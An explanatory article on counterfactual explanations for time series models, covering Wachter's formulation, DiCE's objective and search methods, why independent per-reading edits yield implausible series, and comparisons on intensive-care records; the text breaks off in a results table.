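# Counterfactual explanations for time series: feasibility, actionability and the limits of tabular methods such as DiCE

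## What is a counterfactual explanation of a time series model?

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give another prediction. In the standard example, a bank's model rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the model would have approved the loan had the applicant earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to account for single automated decisions without describing how the model works internally. A time series, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) or the readings from a sensor on a machine, records one or more quantities over time. Its values depend on one another in ways that make a counterfactual harder to construct and judge than one for a loan application, which fits in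 one row of a table.

In *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier that reads an intensive care patient's vital signs over 48 hours and predicts whether the patient will need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, in the next 24. For one patient the model predicts no. The counterfactual shows a change that would have reversed this prediction. It is the same 48 hours, except that systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) falls from 100 to 70. A physician can see from this that the model responds to falling blood pressure, the condition the drug treats. For the same patient DiCE, the best-known counterfactual method for tables, produced an impossible fall in oxygen saturation, from 98 to −98 per cent. Nagesh and colleagues picked this patient to present their own method,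 so the example shows what can go wrong with DiCE but is weak evidence of how often it does.

### The search for a counterfactual

A time series is a grid of numbers X with T rows, one for each time point, and d columns, one for each channel. A channel is a variable recorded over time, x(t, j) is the value of channel j at time point t, and a segment is an unbroken run of time points. With hourly readings of six vital signs (heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, temperature), the patient above has T = 48 and d = 6, or 288 numbers. A single-lead ECG has d = 1. Readings need not be equally spaced. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, note that the gaps between readings can differ between channels and can range from nanoseconds to several minutes.

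The classifier f gives X a score for each class. With two classes, one score between 0 and 1 is enough, so here f(X) is the model's estimated probability that the patient will need the drug. The model predicts "yes" when f(X) is above one half. A counterfactual X′ is a grid of the same shape as X for which f gives a chosen prediction that differs from its prediction for X.

Countless grids meet that condition. Wachter and colleagues wanted the one nearest to the original, the "closest possible world" in a phrase from philosophy, and they look for it by solving

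minimise over X′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(X′) − y′)² + dist(X, X′)

Here y′ is the score one wants the model to give. The squared term is the prediction loss, which shrinks to zero as the score reaches y′. The other term measures how far X′ has moved from the original. The number λ sets the rate of exchange between them. Suppose the patient's score is 0.1, the target is 0.6, and the nearest series with that score lies at distance 3. Leaving the series alone costs 0.25λ and moving to the target costs 3, so of these two options the search prefers no change at all until λ passes 12. For this reason Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly and raise λ until the score is close enough to the target. (Chukwu and colleagues, like many later writers, put λ in front of the distance instead, and then raising it has the opposite effect.)

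The search for a counterfactual uses the same kind of optimiser as training, but it adjusts the input data instead of the model's weights, which stay fixed. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

Much depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

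dist(X, X′) = sum over all t and j of |x(t, j) − x′(t, j)| / MAD(t, j)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a variable's values and their median across the data. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a variable that swings widely from case to case and expensive in one that hardly moves. Adding up absolute differences, as opposed to squared ones, also tends to leave most values untouched. Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT entrance exam. One student has a grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, and the question is what would bring the predicted grade down to the mean. Under plain squared distance, with race restricted to its two codes, the answer includes a grade average of −1.6. Under the distance above, the grade average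 stays at 3.7 and the LSAT score drops to 32.4.

Wachter and colleagues wrote the formula for rows of a table. Applied to a series, it treats each of the T × d cells as a separate variable and does not account for the order of the readings. Their definition of a counterfactual changes some variables on the condition that "all other variables had remained constant", and they call the implied independence of the variables naive.

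### What makes one counterfactual better than another

A counterfactual has *validity* if it changes the model's prediction as intended. The record of another patient, in shock and with every vital sign abnormal, would be valid. But it would explain very little, because all six channels differ from the original and the physician could not tell which difference mattered. It lacks *proximity*, which is closeness to the original series under a stated distance measure.

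A counterfactual can be close to the original and still be hard to understand. If all 288 readings change slightly, each in whichever direction raises the score, the result may be valid and very close to the original, but nobody could describe it in a sentence. In image recognition, changes too slight to see that make a classifier give another label are called adversarial perturbations. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that these are essentially counterfactuals. *Sparsity* rules them out by requiring that only a few values, segments or channels change. Whether a change to a time series is sparse depends on which of these is counted. The falling blood pressure affects one channel of six but perhaps all 48 readings in it. Nagesh and colleagues count channels and so consider it sparse, but it would not be sparse if they counted time points. They argue that counting time points suits brief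 events, such as a single irregular heartbeat, but is a poor fit for slow trends in a few signals.

A sparse counterfactual can still lack *plausibility*, which is how probable it is, judged against real data of the same kind. Raising one oxygen reading from 98 to 105 per cent changes a single number only slightly, but no patient can have the new value. Checking each value against its usual range is not enough. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, also requires a counterfactual to respect the correlations seen in the data. A systolic pressure of 80 and a diastolic pressure of 90 both occur in hospital records, but never as a pair, because the diastolic pressure is by definition the lower one.

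A counterfactual is *feasible* if it could occur in the case at hand, given physical limits, the links between values and the history of that case. If the patient has a pacemaker set to keep the heart at 60 beats a minute or more, a resting rate of 50 is infeasible while the device works. A counterfactual containing that rate may still be plausible, because the rate is common enough among other patients. *FACE* (2019), which introduced a counterfactual method built around feasibility, gives a more obvious example from lending, in which an explanation asks a rejected applicant to be ten years younger. The applicant can't become younger, even though the data may well include people of that age who are otherwise just like them.

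The last property, *actionability*, requires that a particular person can act to bring the counterfactual about. An ECG with a normal rhythm is plausible, and it is feasible for a patient whose heart may recover, but Chukwu and colleagues observe that users cannot change their ECG the way they can change how much they walk. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) ties actionability to the capabilities of the person who has to make the change. A normal ECG that the patient cannot bring about may therefore still be actionable for a cardiologist who can treat the patient with a drug.

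These properties are not nested, so a counterfactual can be actionable without being plausible. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) point out in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* that a person can take possible actions and end up in a state so unlike the training data that the model cannot classify it with confidence.

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that formal definitions of these properties vary widely. Its own definition of feasibility requires a path from the original to the counterfactual through existing data points. Karimi and colleagues treat feasibility and actionability as the same property. Nagesh and colleagues use "plausible" to exclude both unlikely and impossible counterfactuals. Two papers that report plausible counterfactuals may therefore have checked different things.

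### Explaining a prediction and advising a person

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. The first two aims require an account of what the model responds to. The third requires advice, usually called *recourse*. Karimi and colleagues distinguish such an account from recourse by the questions a rejected loan applicant might ask. A profile that would have received the loan answers "Why was I rejected?", and the actions that would have led the applicant to that profile answer "What can I do?"

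In the intensive-care case, the series in which blood pressure falls to 70 is a good explanation but would be dreadful advice, since nobody wants to bring it about. In the reverse case, the model predicts that a patient will receive a vasopressor, and the counterfactual has steady blood pressure, which is at least desirable. But staff can't set blood pressure directly. They give fluids or drugs, which also act on heart rate and other channels, and some of the effect arrives hours later. The 48 recorded hours are also over by the time anyone reads the explanation, so any advice has to concern hours that the model has not yet seen.

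Formally, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change δ such that f(X + δ) gives the chosen prediction. For recourse, Karimi and colleagues replace the change with an action. They look for the least costly action open to the person such that f gives the chosen prediction for the resulting input, including the action's effects on all the other variables.

This formulation requires a good deal of knowledge that the explanation could do without. Someone has to know which actions are available and assign each one a cost, which differs from distance. Spending $500 and saving $500 change a bank balance by the same amount, but most people find spending much easier. A patient who takes too much headache medicine may put in more effort than one who takes the right dose, yet still have the headache, so a higher cost can go with a smaller change in symptoms.

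The most demanding requirement for recommending an action is causal knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. Karimi and colleagues stress that observational data alone cannot in general reveal these relations. Explaining a prediction requires only the relation between inputs and output, which anyone with access to the model can probe. A recommendation also depends on conditions staying the same, so that what would have worked last month will work next month. Chukwu and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in health care.

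The independence assumption is defensible when the goal is explanation. Wachter and colleagues argue that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and that it is sensible to model those mistakes as independent of one another. This argument applies fairly well to time series. A loose sensor can spoil one reading and leave its neighbours intact, so a counterfactual with a single absurd spike may show an engineer that the prediction depends on a value that faulty equipment could produce. An impossible series still gives true information about f, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves on the patients it will be used on, and nobody could use it as a plan.

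In practice, explanation and recommendation overlap. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than fifty methods, mostly for tabular data, and found that the vast majority generate explanations, not recommendations. People who read these explanations may still take them as advice. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) describe the same double role in time series work, where a counterfactual for a heart-rate record can be read as lifestyle advice. They conclude that a counterfactual in this role must do more than flip the prediction. Chukwu and colleagues warn that a technique that helps a developer with debugging may mislead the user of a health app.

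### Families of time series methods

Schlegel and Seidl sort the methods for time series into six families: optimisation-based methods, which derive from the formula above; evolutionary methods; instance-based methods, which start from real series; latent space methods, which rely on generative models; segment-based methods; and hybrids. *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026) groups them differently, with separate categories for methods guided by shapelets (short stretches typical of a class) and methods guided by saliency (a measure of which time points most influence the prediction). *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) learns a policy that removes the need for a new search for each series. Chukwu and colleagues tabulate 21 methods by mechanism and list only one, CounTS, under causality.

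## How does DiCE find counterfactuals, and what does it do with a time series?

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) extends the search of Wachter and colleagues from one counterfactual to a set. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed it for people who have received an unfavourable decision. A single counterfactual may require a change the person can't make, so DiCE looks for several that differ from one another. In one example, a model predicts that a single woman of 22, a high-school graduate working 45 hours a week in a service job, earns no more than $50,000 a year. In one counterfactual, she is 34, self-employed and has a doctorate. In another, she is married, has a professional degree and works 57 hours a week.

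### The objective

A tabular input is a row x with n columns. To find k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once, DiCE solves

minimise over c₁, …, cₖ:  average of loss(cᵢ) + λ₁ · average of dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms come from Wachter and colleagues and are averaged over the set. The third has a minus sign because it rewards diversity. Mothilal and colleagues compared several settings of the weights and chose λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.

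The prediction loss is a hinge loss:

loss(c) = max(0, 1 − z · ln(f(c) / (1 − f(c))))

Here z is 1 if the wanted prediction is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". When the target is "yes", the loss is 3.2 for a score of 0.1, 1 for a score of 0.5, and zero for any score above about 0.73. A squared loss with a target score of 1 would keep favoring larger changes well after the prediction had flipped. Mothilal and colleagues report that other losses drove numerical columns to their extreme values and that the hinge loss stopped this.

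For numerical columns, dist is Wachter and colleagues' MAD-scaled distance, averaged over the columns instead of summed. A categorical column, such as occupation, contributes 1 if its value changes and 0 otherwise.

K is a k × k matrix of similarities, with 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)) in row i and column j. Each counterfactual has similarity 1 with itself, so the diagonal consists of ones. For two counterfactuals at distance D from each other, the determinant is

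det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + D)²

If the two counterfactuals are identical, the distance D between them is 0 and so is the determinant. At D = 1 their similarity is 1/2 and the determinant is 0.75. At D = 4 their similarity is 1/5 and the determinant is 0.96, so most of the reward comes from the first unit of distance.

Separating the counterfactuals also increases the proximity penalty. If two counterfactuals a distance D apart differ from the original in opposite directions or in different columns, their average distance from it is D/2, so the penalty is D/4 at λ₁ = 0.5. Increasing D from 0 to 1 raises the diversity term by 0.75 and the penalty by 0.25. Increasing D from 1 to 4 raises the diversity term by another 0.21 and the penalty by another 0.75. Ignoring the prediction loss, the best separation is exactly D = 1.

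DiCE minimises the objective by gradient descent, in at most 5,000 steps, which requires a differentiable model such as a neural network. Afterwards, it takes the numerical columns that have changed only slightly and moves them back towards their original values, one at a time, for as long as the prediction stays flipped. A change counts as slight if it is below both the column's MAD and the 10th percentile of the column's deviations from its median. This is the only part of the method aimed directly at sparsity, since the objective has no term for the number of changed columns.

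Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, which have between 5 and 20 columns. Nearly all the counterfactuals were valid, even when they asked for ten at a time. The counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as those of the comparison methods, though further from the original. The study had no human participants. As a stand-in for a person's understanding, they trained a simple classifier on only the original and its counterfactuals, then checked how well it imitated the model on cases near the original. With four counterfactuals on the income data, the classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model around the case.

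### Random, genetic and tree-based searches

DiCE's Python library, dice-ml, is widely used, with more than three million downloads according to pepy.tech's *dice-ml*. The same page dates the latest version, 0.12, to July 2025. Besides gradient descent, the library offers three search methods that need only a model's predictions. InterpretML's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, from the project that hosts the library, demonstrates all three on the income data.

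The random search begins with 1,000 copies of the original row. According to InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random*, it draws a value for every column of every copy, independently and within that column's range. On each pass, it picks one column per copy at random and inserts the drawn value, keeping any earlier changes. It makes at least two passes, stops once it has enough valid rows, and picks among them at random, regardless of their distance from the original. In InterpretML's demonstration, a 27-year-old blue-collar worker gets four counterfactuals in which he has an associate degree and is 87, 67, 61 or 72 years old.

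The genetic search keeps a population of ten rows for each counterfactual requested. By default it starts from the nearest training rows that the model puts in the desired class. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_genetic* shows that when the search combines two parent rows, each column of the new row has a 40 per cent chance of coming from the first parent, a 40 per cent chance of coming from the second, and a 20 per cent chance of a random mutation. To mutate a numerical column, the code draws a value between the column's minimum and that same minimum, apparently by mistake, so every mutated number takes the lowest permitted value. The search ranks rows by prediction loss, distance and number of changed columns. InterpretML's parameter reference, *dice_ml.explainer_interfaces package*, lists a diversity weight for this search, but the loss in the code has no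 diversity term.

The tree-based search returns the training rows closest to the original among those the model puts in the desired class. It finds them with a KD tree, a data structure for looking up neighbours quickly. For the 27-year-old, it returns four people aged 26 to 28, all married and with a degree. InterpretML gives feasibility as the reason for using training rows. Each row describes a real person, but this worker may not be able to become like them.

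### The user's controls, and what the authors say about feasibility

A user can choose which columns may vary, which fixes all the others, and can set a permitted range for each column. The default range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the training data. In the gradient search, the user can also weight columns to penalize some changes more heavily than others. InterpretML's published code for this search applies these controls one column at a time. It blocks any update to a fixed column, and after every step it moves any out-of-range value back to the nearest limit.

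"Features do not exist in a vacuum", Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge, and changing each one independently can produce a counterfactual in which someone gets a higher degree and becomes younger. On the income data, they counted a counterfactual as infeasible if it raised someone's degree without raising their age, or if it lowered their education. Nearly 80 per cent of the counterfactuals changed education, and more than a third of those were infeasible. Among people who already had a master's degree or more, almost half of the changes in education were infeasible.

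Their remedy was a filter that discards any counterfactual violating a causal link between two columns. The user lists the linked pairs and the direction of each link. The researchers thought building these constraints into the search would be more efficient but left that for future work, which later led to a separate method based on a generative model. When Microsoft released the library, its announcement, *Open-source library provides explanation for machine learning through diverse counterfactuals*, listed causal feasibility as an objective alongside diversity and proximity, but the formula above includes only the last two.

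InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* calls permitted ranges "one of the simplest forms of feasibility". It notes that an age of 20 is possible but nobody can go from 22 to 20, and says a future release will support such constraints. Users can already prevent this particular error by running DiCE for one person at a time, with an age range that starts at that person's current age. But a range cannot require age to increase when education does.

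### A 48-hour record as 288 columns

DiCE accepts a time series once the user flattens it into a row. The intensive-care record from the previous section becomes 288 columns with names like "systolic pressure, hour 17". A few lines of code reshape the row into a grid before passing it to the classifier f, so f can be any model that takes a time series as input. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* requires the user to fill in any missing values first. For irregular hospital readings, some of the 288 numbers will therefore be estimates before the search begins.

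Flattening keeps every number but drops the order, so time order can affect the result only through f. If we shuffle the 288 columns in the same way for the original, the counterfactuals and the MADs, the same scaled differences are added in a different order, and every distance stays the same. The determinant stays the same too, because the matrix K is built from distances alone. If the code around f undoes the shuffle before calling the model, the prediction loss is also unchanged. The whole objective is then identical, and the best counterfactuals for the shuffled record are the shuffled versions of the best ones for the real record.

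Suppose four hourly readings of systolic pressure are all 100, with a MAD of 10 in each hour. Changing them to 95, 90, 85 and 80 gives scaled differences of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. Changing them to 80, 95, 85 and 90 gives the same total. If f also gives both sequences the same score, DiCE's objective doesn't favor the steady fall over the zigzag.

With more than one counterfactual, the diversity term can favour the zigzag. For example, two counterfactuals might each lower systolic pressure by one MAD for six hours, the first in hours 20 to 25 and the second in hours 21 to 26. These describe nearly the same episode and differ in only two readings. If the first instead lowers the even hours from 20 to 30 and the second the odd hours from 21 to 31, each is still the same distance from the original, but the two differ in twelve readings. InterpretML's PyTorch code sums the differences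 for the diversity term, which gives determinants of 0.89 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second. (The paper's formula averages over the 288 columns, which gives 0.014 and 0.078.) If f responds to average pressure, all four counterfactuals get the same score, so the scattered pair does better on the objective. A pair with one fall in hours 10 to 15 and another in hours 30 to 35 would offer two useful alternatives, but its determinant is the same as the scattered pair's.

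The number of columns makes this worse. The best separation worked out above was 1, which under the paper's formula is an average of one MAD per column, or 288 MADs across 288 columns. Few readings can move more than several MADs without leaving their range, so the difference has to be spread over dozens of readings. In the PyTorch code, which averages for proximity but not for diversity, the same calculation gives a total of about 12 MADs.

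The step that undoes small changes also treats each reading separately. If a counterfactual lowers four successive pressure readings by 1, 2, 5 and 10, this step may undo the first two changes because they are small and the prediction stays the same without them, which turns a gradual fall into a sudden drop.

The other three searches also have problems with time series. The random search replaces single readings with values from anywhere in their range, so after ten passes a copy has up to ten isolated jumps scattered over six channels. In the genetic search, a new record takes about 115 readings from each of two parents and sets about 58 others to their minimum. Two successive readings come from the same parent only 32 per cent of the time. Selection removes the worst of these records, but its distance and sparsity criteria do not depend on the order of the readings. The tree-based search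 avoids these problems by returning another patient's whole record, which covers a real 48 hours but probably differs from the original in almost every column. Its measure of closeness is also questionable, because scikit-learn, which supplies the tree, uses Euclidean distance by default, and DiCE builds the tree from readings in their original units. Blood pressure, which varies by tens of units, therefore affects the distance far more than temperature, which varies by a degree or two.

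### What a range per column can express

DiCE's controls can express some facts about a patient well. Limiting the 48 oxygen columns to a range of 0 to 100 excludes values like the −98 per cent that Nagesh and colleagues obtained. Fixing all six channels for the first 24 hours (144 columns) keeps the early part of the record unchanged, but the tree-based search is then of little use because it would need a second patient with the same 144 readings. Letting only the 48 systolic columns vary confines the counterfactual to one channel, but the user must know in advance which channel to pick.

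This last control can also be used to test whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. InterpretML calls a feature necessary if changing it alone changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same however the other features change. It extends both ideas to sets of features, and for a time series the natural sets are channels and segments. If DiCE finds a counterfactual when only systolic pressure may vary, then systolic pressure is necessary in this sense. Sufficiency is harder to establish, because DiCE may fail to find a counterfactual that exists.

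These controls cannot express a relation between columns. Diastolic pressure must stay below systolic pressure in the same hour, so the limit for one depends on the value of the other, but a permitted range has fixed endpoints. Ranges of 90 to 180 for systolic and 40 to 85 for diastolic would keep every combination in the right order. They would also exclude 150 over 95, which is common in people with high blood pressure, and 80 over 50, the sort of reading needed in a counterfactual about vasopressors.

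Limits on the speed of change present the same difficulty. Suppose pressure should not change by more than 20 from one hour to the next. If the original series is steady at 100, allowing a range of 90 to 110 in every hour guarantees this, but the pressure can then never fall to 70. Ranges that move down gradually from 100 to 70 would allow the fall, but the user would have to choose the counterfactual's path before running the search.

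Filtering, which Mothilal and colleagues used for education and age, can enforce any relation that a user can write down, but it discards a larger share of counterfactuals as the number of relations grows. One channel has 47 pairs of successive hours. If each pair independently had a 90 per cent chance of obeying the speed limit, only about one counterfactual in 140 would pass.

### Summary features in place of readings

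One can instead describe each channel by a few summary features, such as its mean, its slope (the average change per hour) and its peak. Six channels then give 18 columns, about as many as in the largest table on which Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE. Counterfactuals become easier to put into words, because "mean systolic pressure 12 lower" is one change, while the flattened row might need 48. Irregular readings matter less, since one can calculate a mean or a slope without a value for every hour. Ranges can also limit how a channel changes over time. Limiting the slope to between −1 and 1 per hour constrains 48 readings jointly, which no set of ranges on the readings themselves could do without excluding much else.

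The main drawback is that DiCE then explains a different model. The classifier has to take the 18 summaries as its input, so a network trained on full series needs a replacement, which may be less accurate. Converting the summaries back into a series doesn't solve this, because many series share a given mean, slope and peak, and the original network may change its prediction for some of them but not others. Timing is also lost, so a peak of 160 looks the same at hour 3 and at hour 47. If an ECG diagnosis rests on one irregular beat, the mean, slope and peak would probably not capture that beat.

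Summary features also bring back the problem of linked columns. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure has a mean of 100 and a peak of 110. DiCE can raise the mean to 115 without changing the peak, even though a series can't have a mean above its peak. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, found a similar problem with another kind of derived column. They represent a measurement such as temperature with three numbers for how far it counts as low, medium and high, which must add up to 1. DiCE, they write, "relies on a hypothesis of feature independence", so it can return values such as 0, 1 and 0.2. They replace the three numbers with one that determines all three and that DiCE can change freely within its range.

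The same idea helps with the mean and the peak. If the second column holds the amount by which the peak exceeds the mean, a lower limit of zero stops the peak from falling below the mean. The idea also works on raw readings if each channel is stored as its first value and the 47 changes from hour to hour. A range on each change then enforces the speed limit. But altering one of these columns shifts every later reading by the same amount, so a brief dip takes two changes, one down and one back up. The absolute limits also stop being simple ranges, because the pressure at hour 40 is now the sum of 40 columns.

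## Why do independent changes to time points produce impossible series?

Neighbouring readings in a time series usually resemble each other. If a patient's systolic pressure is 120 at noon, it will probably be near 120 at one o'clock. Readings of 120, 170 and 120 in successive hours look suspicious, although each value is common on its own. Schlegel and Seidl note that a change at one time point may therefore require correlated changes at others. If a search penalises the change to each reading separately, nothing in it favours those other changes, and each one increases the total penalty.

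### Five correlated readings

Suppose one channel has five time points, and their readings across real series follow a joint normal distribution. Each reading has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between two readings is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps between them. The correlation is therefore 0.9 for neighbours, 0.81 for readings two steps apart and 0.66 for the first and last. The original series is 0 at every point, and a linear model uses only the middle reading, which must rise by 2 to change the prediction.

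If distance is the sum of absolute changes (the L1 distance), the closest counterfactual is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0), at a distance of 2. The value 2 is unremarkable by itself, since about one reading in 44 is higher. But when both neighbours are 0, a real middle reading has mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a 2 there is more than six standard deviations from the mean.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the series is as a whole. For a series that departs from the mean by δ, its square is

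D² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, here a 5 × 5 grid with 0.9 to the power |s − t| in row s and column t. If the readings were uncorrelated, D² would be the plain sum of squares, which is 4. With the correlations it is 38.1. Real series from this distribution have an average D² of 5.

The alternative is to move the other readings along with the middle one. The series (1.62, 1.8, 2, 1.8, 1.62) gets the same prediction and has a D² of only 4, but its L1 distance is 8.84. A compromise that changes three points has intermediate values of both D² and L1 distance.

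| Counterfactual | Points changed | L1 cost | D² | Real series further from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 38.1 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| (0, 0.99, 2, 0.99, 0) | 3 | 3.99 | 19.3 | 1 in 580 |
| (1.62, 1.8, 2, 1.8, 1.62) | 5 | 8.84 | 4 | 55 in 100 |

More frequent readings and longer series both make the conflict worse. If the five readings are hourly and a new sensor records the same quantity every six minutes, the correlation between neighbours rises to about 0.99, and changing a single reading by 2 gives a D² of about 380. In a long hourly series, the total absolute change is still 2 for the one-point edit but up to 38 for the coherent edit, which fades out gradually on both sides.

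### The most plausible edit for a linear model

The coherent edit in the last row comes from a general formula. Suppose a linear model gives time point t the weight w(t), and its score must rise by c. Starting from the mean, the most plausible edit solves

minimise δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ  subject to  wᵀδ = c

At the minimum, the gradient of the first expression has to be proportional to the gradient of the constraint, so Σ⁻¹δ = νw for some number ν, and therefore δ = νΣw. Putting this into the constraint gives ν = c / (wᵀΣw), and the solution is

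δ* = c · Σw / (wᵀΣw),  with  D² = c² / (wᵀΣw)

The edit is proportional to Σw, the covariance matrix times the model's weights. Multiplying by Σ spreads the change from the points the model uses to the points that correlate with them. In the example, w is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so Σw is the middle column of Σ, (0.81, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.81), and doubling it gives the coherent edit. For normal data, δ* is also the average of all real series whose score is c above the mean.

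The variance of the model's score across real series is wᵀΣw, so D² is the square of the number of standard deviations the score has to move. If the score often varies by c in real data, a plausible counterfactual always exists, but it is difficult to get the search to find it.

Minimising the L1 distance under the same constraint gives a different answer. A unit of change at time t moves the score by w(t), so the smallest total change is made entirely at the point with the largest weight, and its size is c divided by that weight. The covariance matrix has no effect on this solution. The two answers agree if the model uses only one point and that point is uncorrelated with the rest, which is roughly how a tabular method treats every column. When readings are correlated, limiting how many of them may change can raise the minimum D² but never lower it.

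How far the two goals diverge depends on which features of the series determine the model's output. Suppose the output depends on the average of the five points, and the average must rise by 2. Any upward changes that add up to 10 will do this, so the spike (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) and the nearly level change (1.92, 2.04, 2.08, 2.04, 1.92) both have an L1 distance of 10. Their D² values are 953 and 4.7. Minimising the number of changed points would favour the spike. For a model that responds to slow trends, then, a coherent counterfactual may be as close to the original in L1 distance as an incoherent one, but the method needs another criterion to choose between them.

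Applying this to a real classifier requires approximation. For a neural network, the gradient of the score can replace w when the changes are small. Real vital signs are not normally distributed, and the covariance matrix of a 48-hour record with six channels has 41,616 distinct entries to estimate. The original series is also rarely at the mean. If it is unusual, minimising D² for the whole counterfactual would pull it towards an average patient, even in ways irrelevant to the prediction, so the search still needs a proximity term.

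### Four kinds of failure

An edited series can be impossible for several reasons, and DiCE's permitted ranges deal with only one of them.

| Failure | Example from intensive care | Do permitted ranges prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A value out of range | Oxygen saturation of 105 per cent | Yes, if each column holds a reading and the limits are physical ones |
| A sudden jump | Body temperature of 37, 40 and 37 degrees in successive hours | Only if the ranges are too narrow for slow changes as well |
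| Channels that contradict each other | Diastolic pressure above systolic | Only if the two ranges do not overlap |
| A past change with no later effect | Extra fluid at hour 10, with every later reading as recorded | No |

Even the first row depends on suitable limits. DiCE takes its default limits from the training data, so if a detached sensor once recorded an oxygen saturation of zero, DiCE allows zero for every patient until someone sets a better limit.

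*Physics-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series* (Patil, Ji and Aydin, 2026) sets rules against the first three failures for a model that predicts bursts of high-energy particles from the Sun. The model's three channels measure the flow of protons above 10, 50 and 100 million electronvolts, averaged over time windows. One rule keeps each average within its historical range. Another requires the first channel to be at least as high as the second, and the second at least as high as the third, because any proton above 50 million electronvolts is also above 10 million. The third limits how much each average can change from one window to the next. Patil and colleagues had to extend DiCE's genetic search to handle the ordering. They compared the result with ordinary DiCE on distance, sparsity, diversity and running time, but did not count how often ordinary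 DiCE breaks each rule, so their comparison doesn't show which failure is most common.

Unlike the others, the fourth failure may not be visible in the series itself. Nagesh and colleagues' records include treatments such as fluids and drugs alongside the vital signs. A counterfactual could add a dose of fluid at hour 10 and leave the blood pressure from hour 11 onwards unchanged. Many patients have received fluid and shown no response, so the series may be plausible, but it is a poor estimate of what would have happened to this patient if staff had given the fluid.

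A statistically coherent edit can still be impossible to carry out. In the five-point example, the coherent edit raises the two readings before the middle one to 1.62 and 1.8. That is reasonable for a description of another series that might have occurred, but somebody who intervenes at the third time point cannot change the first two readings, because they have already happened. If each reading is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, which produces exactly the correlations above, then raising the third reading by 2 gives, on average, (0, 0, 2, 1.8, 1.62). Of the two edited series, only this one could result from an action at the third time point, but a method that selects purely for plausibility would reject it because its D² is 21.1, far worse than the coherent edit's 4.

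Users can also choose which columns may vary, and this choice can rule out changes that never happen to anyone. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how much difference it makes. They trained a random forest to predict acute respiratory failure from 1,350 features of a patient's hospital record at admission, then used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each test-set patient whom the model predicted to have it. They compared the changes in each counterfactual with those seen in real patients over their first four hours in hospital.

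When every feature could vary, 74 per cent of the counterfactuals altered at least one feature that had not changed in any patient. About half altered a feature such as the hospital ward or the patient's religion. Fewer than a third of the patients got even one counterfactual made up only of changes seen before. When only the twenty features derived from vital signs could vary, all the counterfactuals were made up of such changes, but DiCE found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients, compared with all 229 when every feature could vary.

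The records in this experiment are single rows, not series, so the 74 per cent is not an estimate for time series. The test is also lenient in one way, because it checks whether patients have changed like this, not whether anyone could make them do so. Still, the loss of nearly half the patients shows a risk of restricting columns. If a model relies heavily on features that can't change, no realistic counterfactual will be found for many people.

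### DiCE on intensive care records

Nagesh and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of falling oxygen saturation, made the most direct comparison of DiCE with another method on patients' time series. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of about 53,000 de-identified patients admitted to a Boston hospital, and predicted the need for a ventilator and for a vasopressor. They generated counterfactuals with DiCE and with their own CF-VAE, a generative model trained to output a counterfactual directly.

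DiCE's counterfactual in that example lowers heart rate from 60 to −60, as well as oxygen saturation from 98 to −98. Neither change would be relevant to a physician deciding on a vasopressor. Blood pressure would be relevant, but the counterfactual hardly changes it.

Nagesh and colleagues compared the methods across test patients using several measures. To judge plausibility, they fitted a kernel density estimate to the training data. This places a small bell curve on every training patient and adds the curves together, so a counterfactual gets a high likelihood if it lies close to many real patients. Three physicians also rated counterfactuals without knowing which method had produced them. A counterfactual passed only if it was both plausible and relevant to the treatment.

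| Measure | Ventilator, DiCE | Ventilator, CF-VAE | Vasopressor, DiCE | Vasopressor, CF-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
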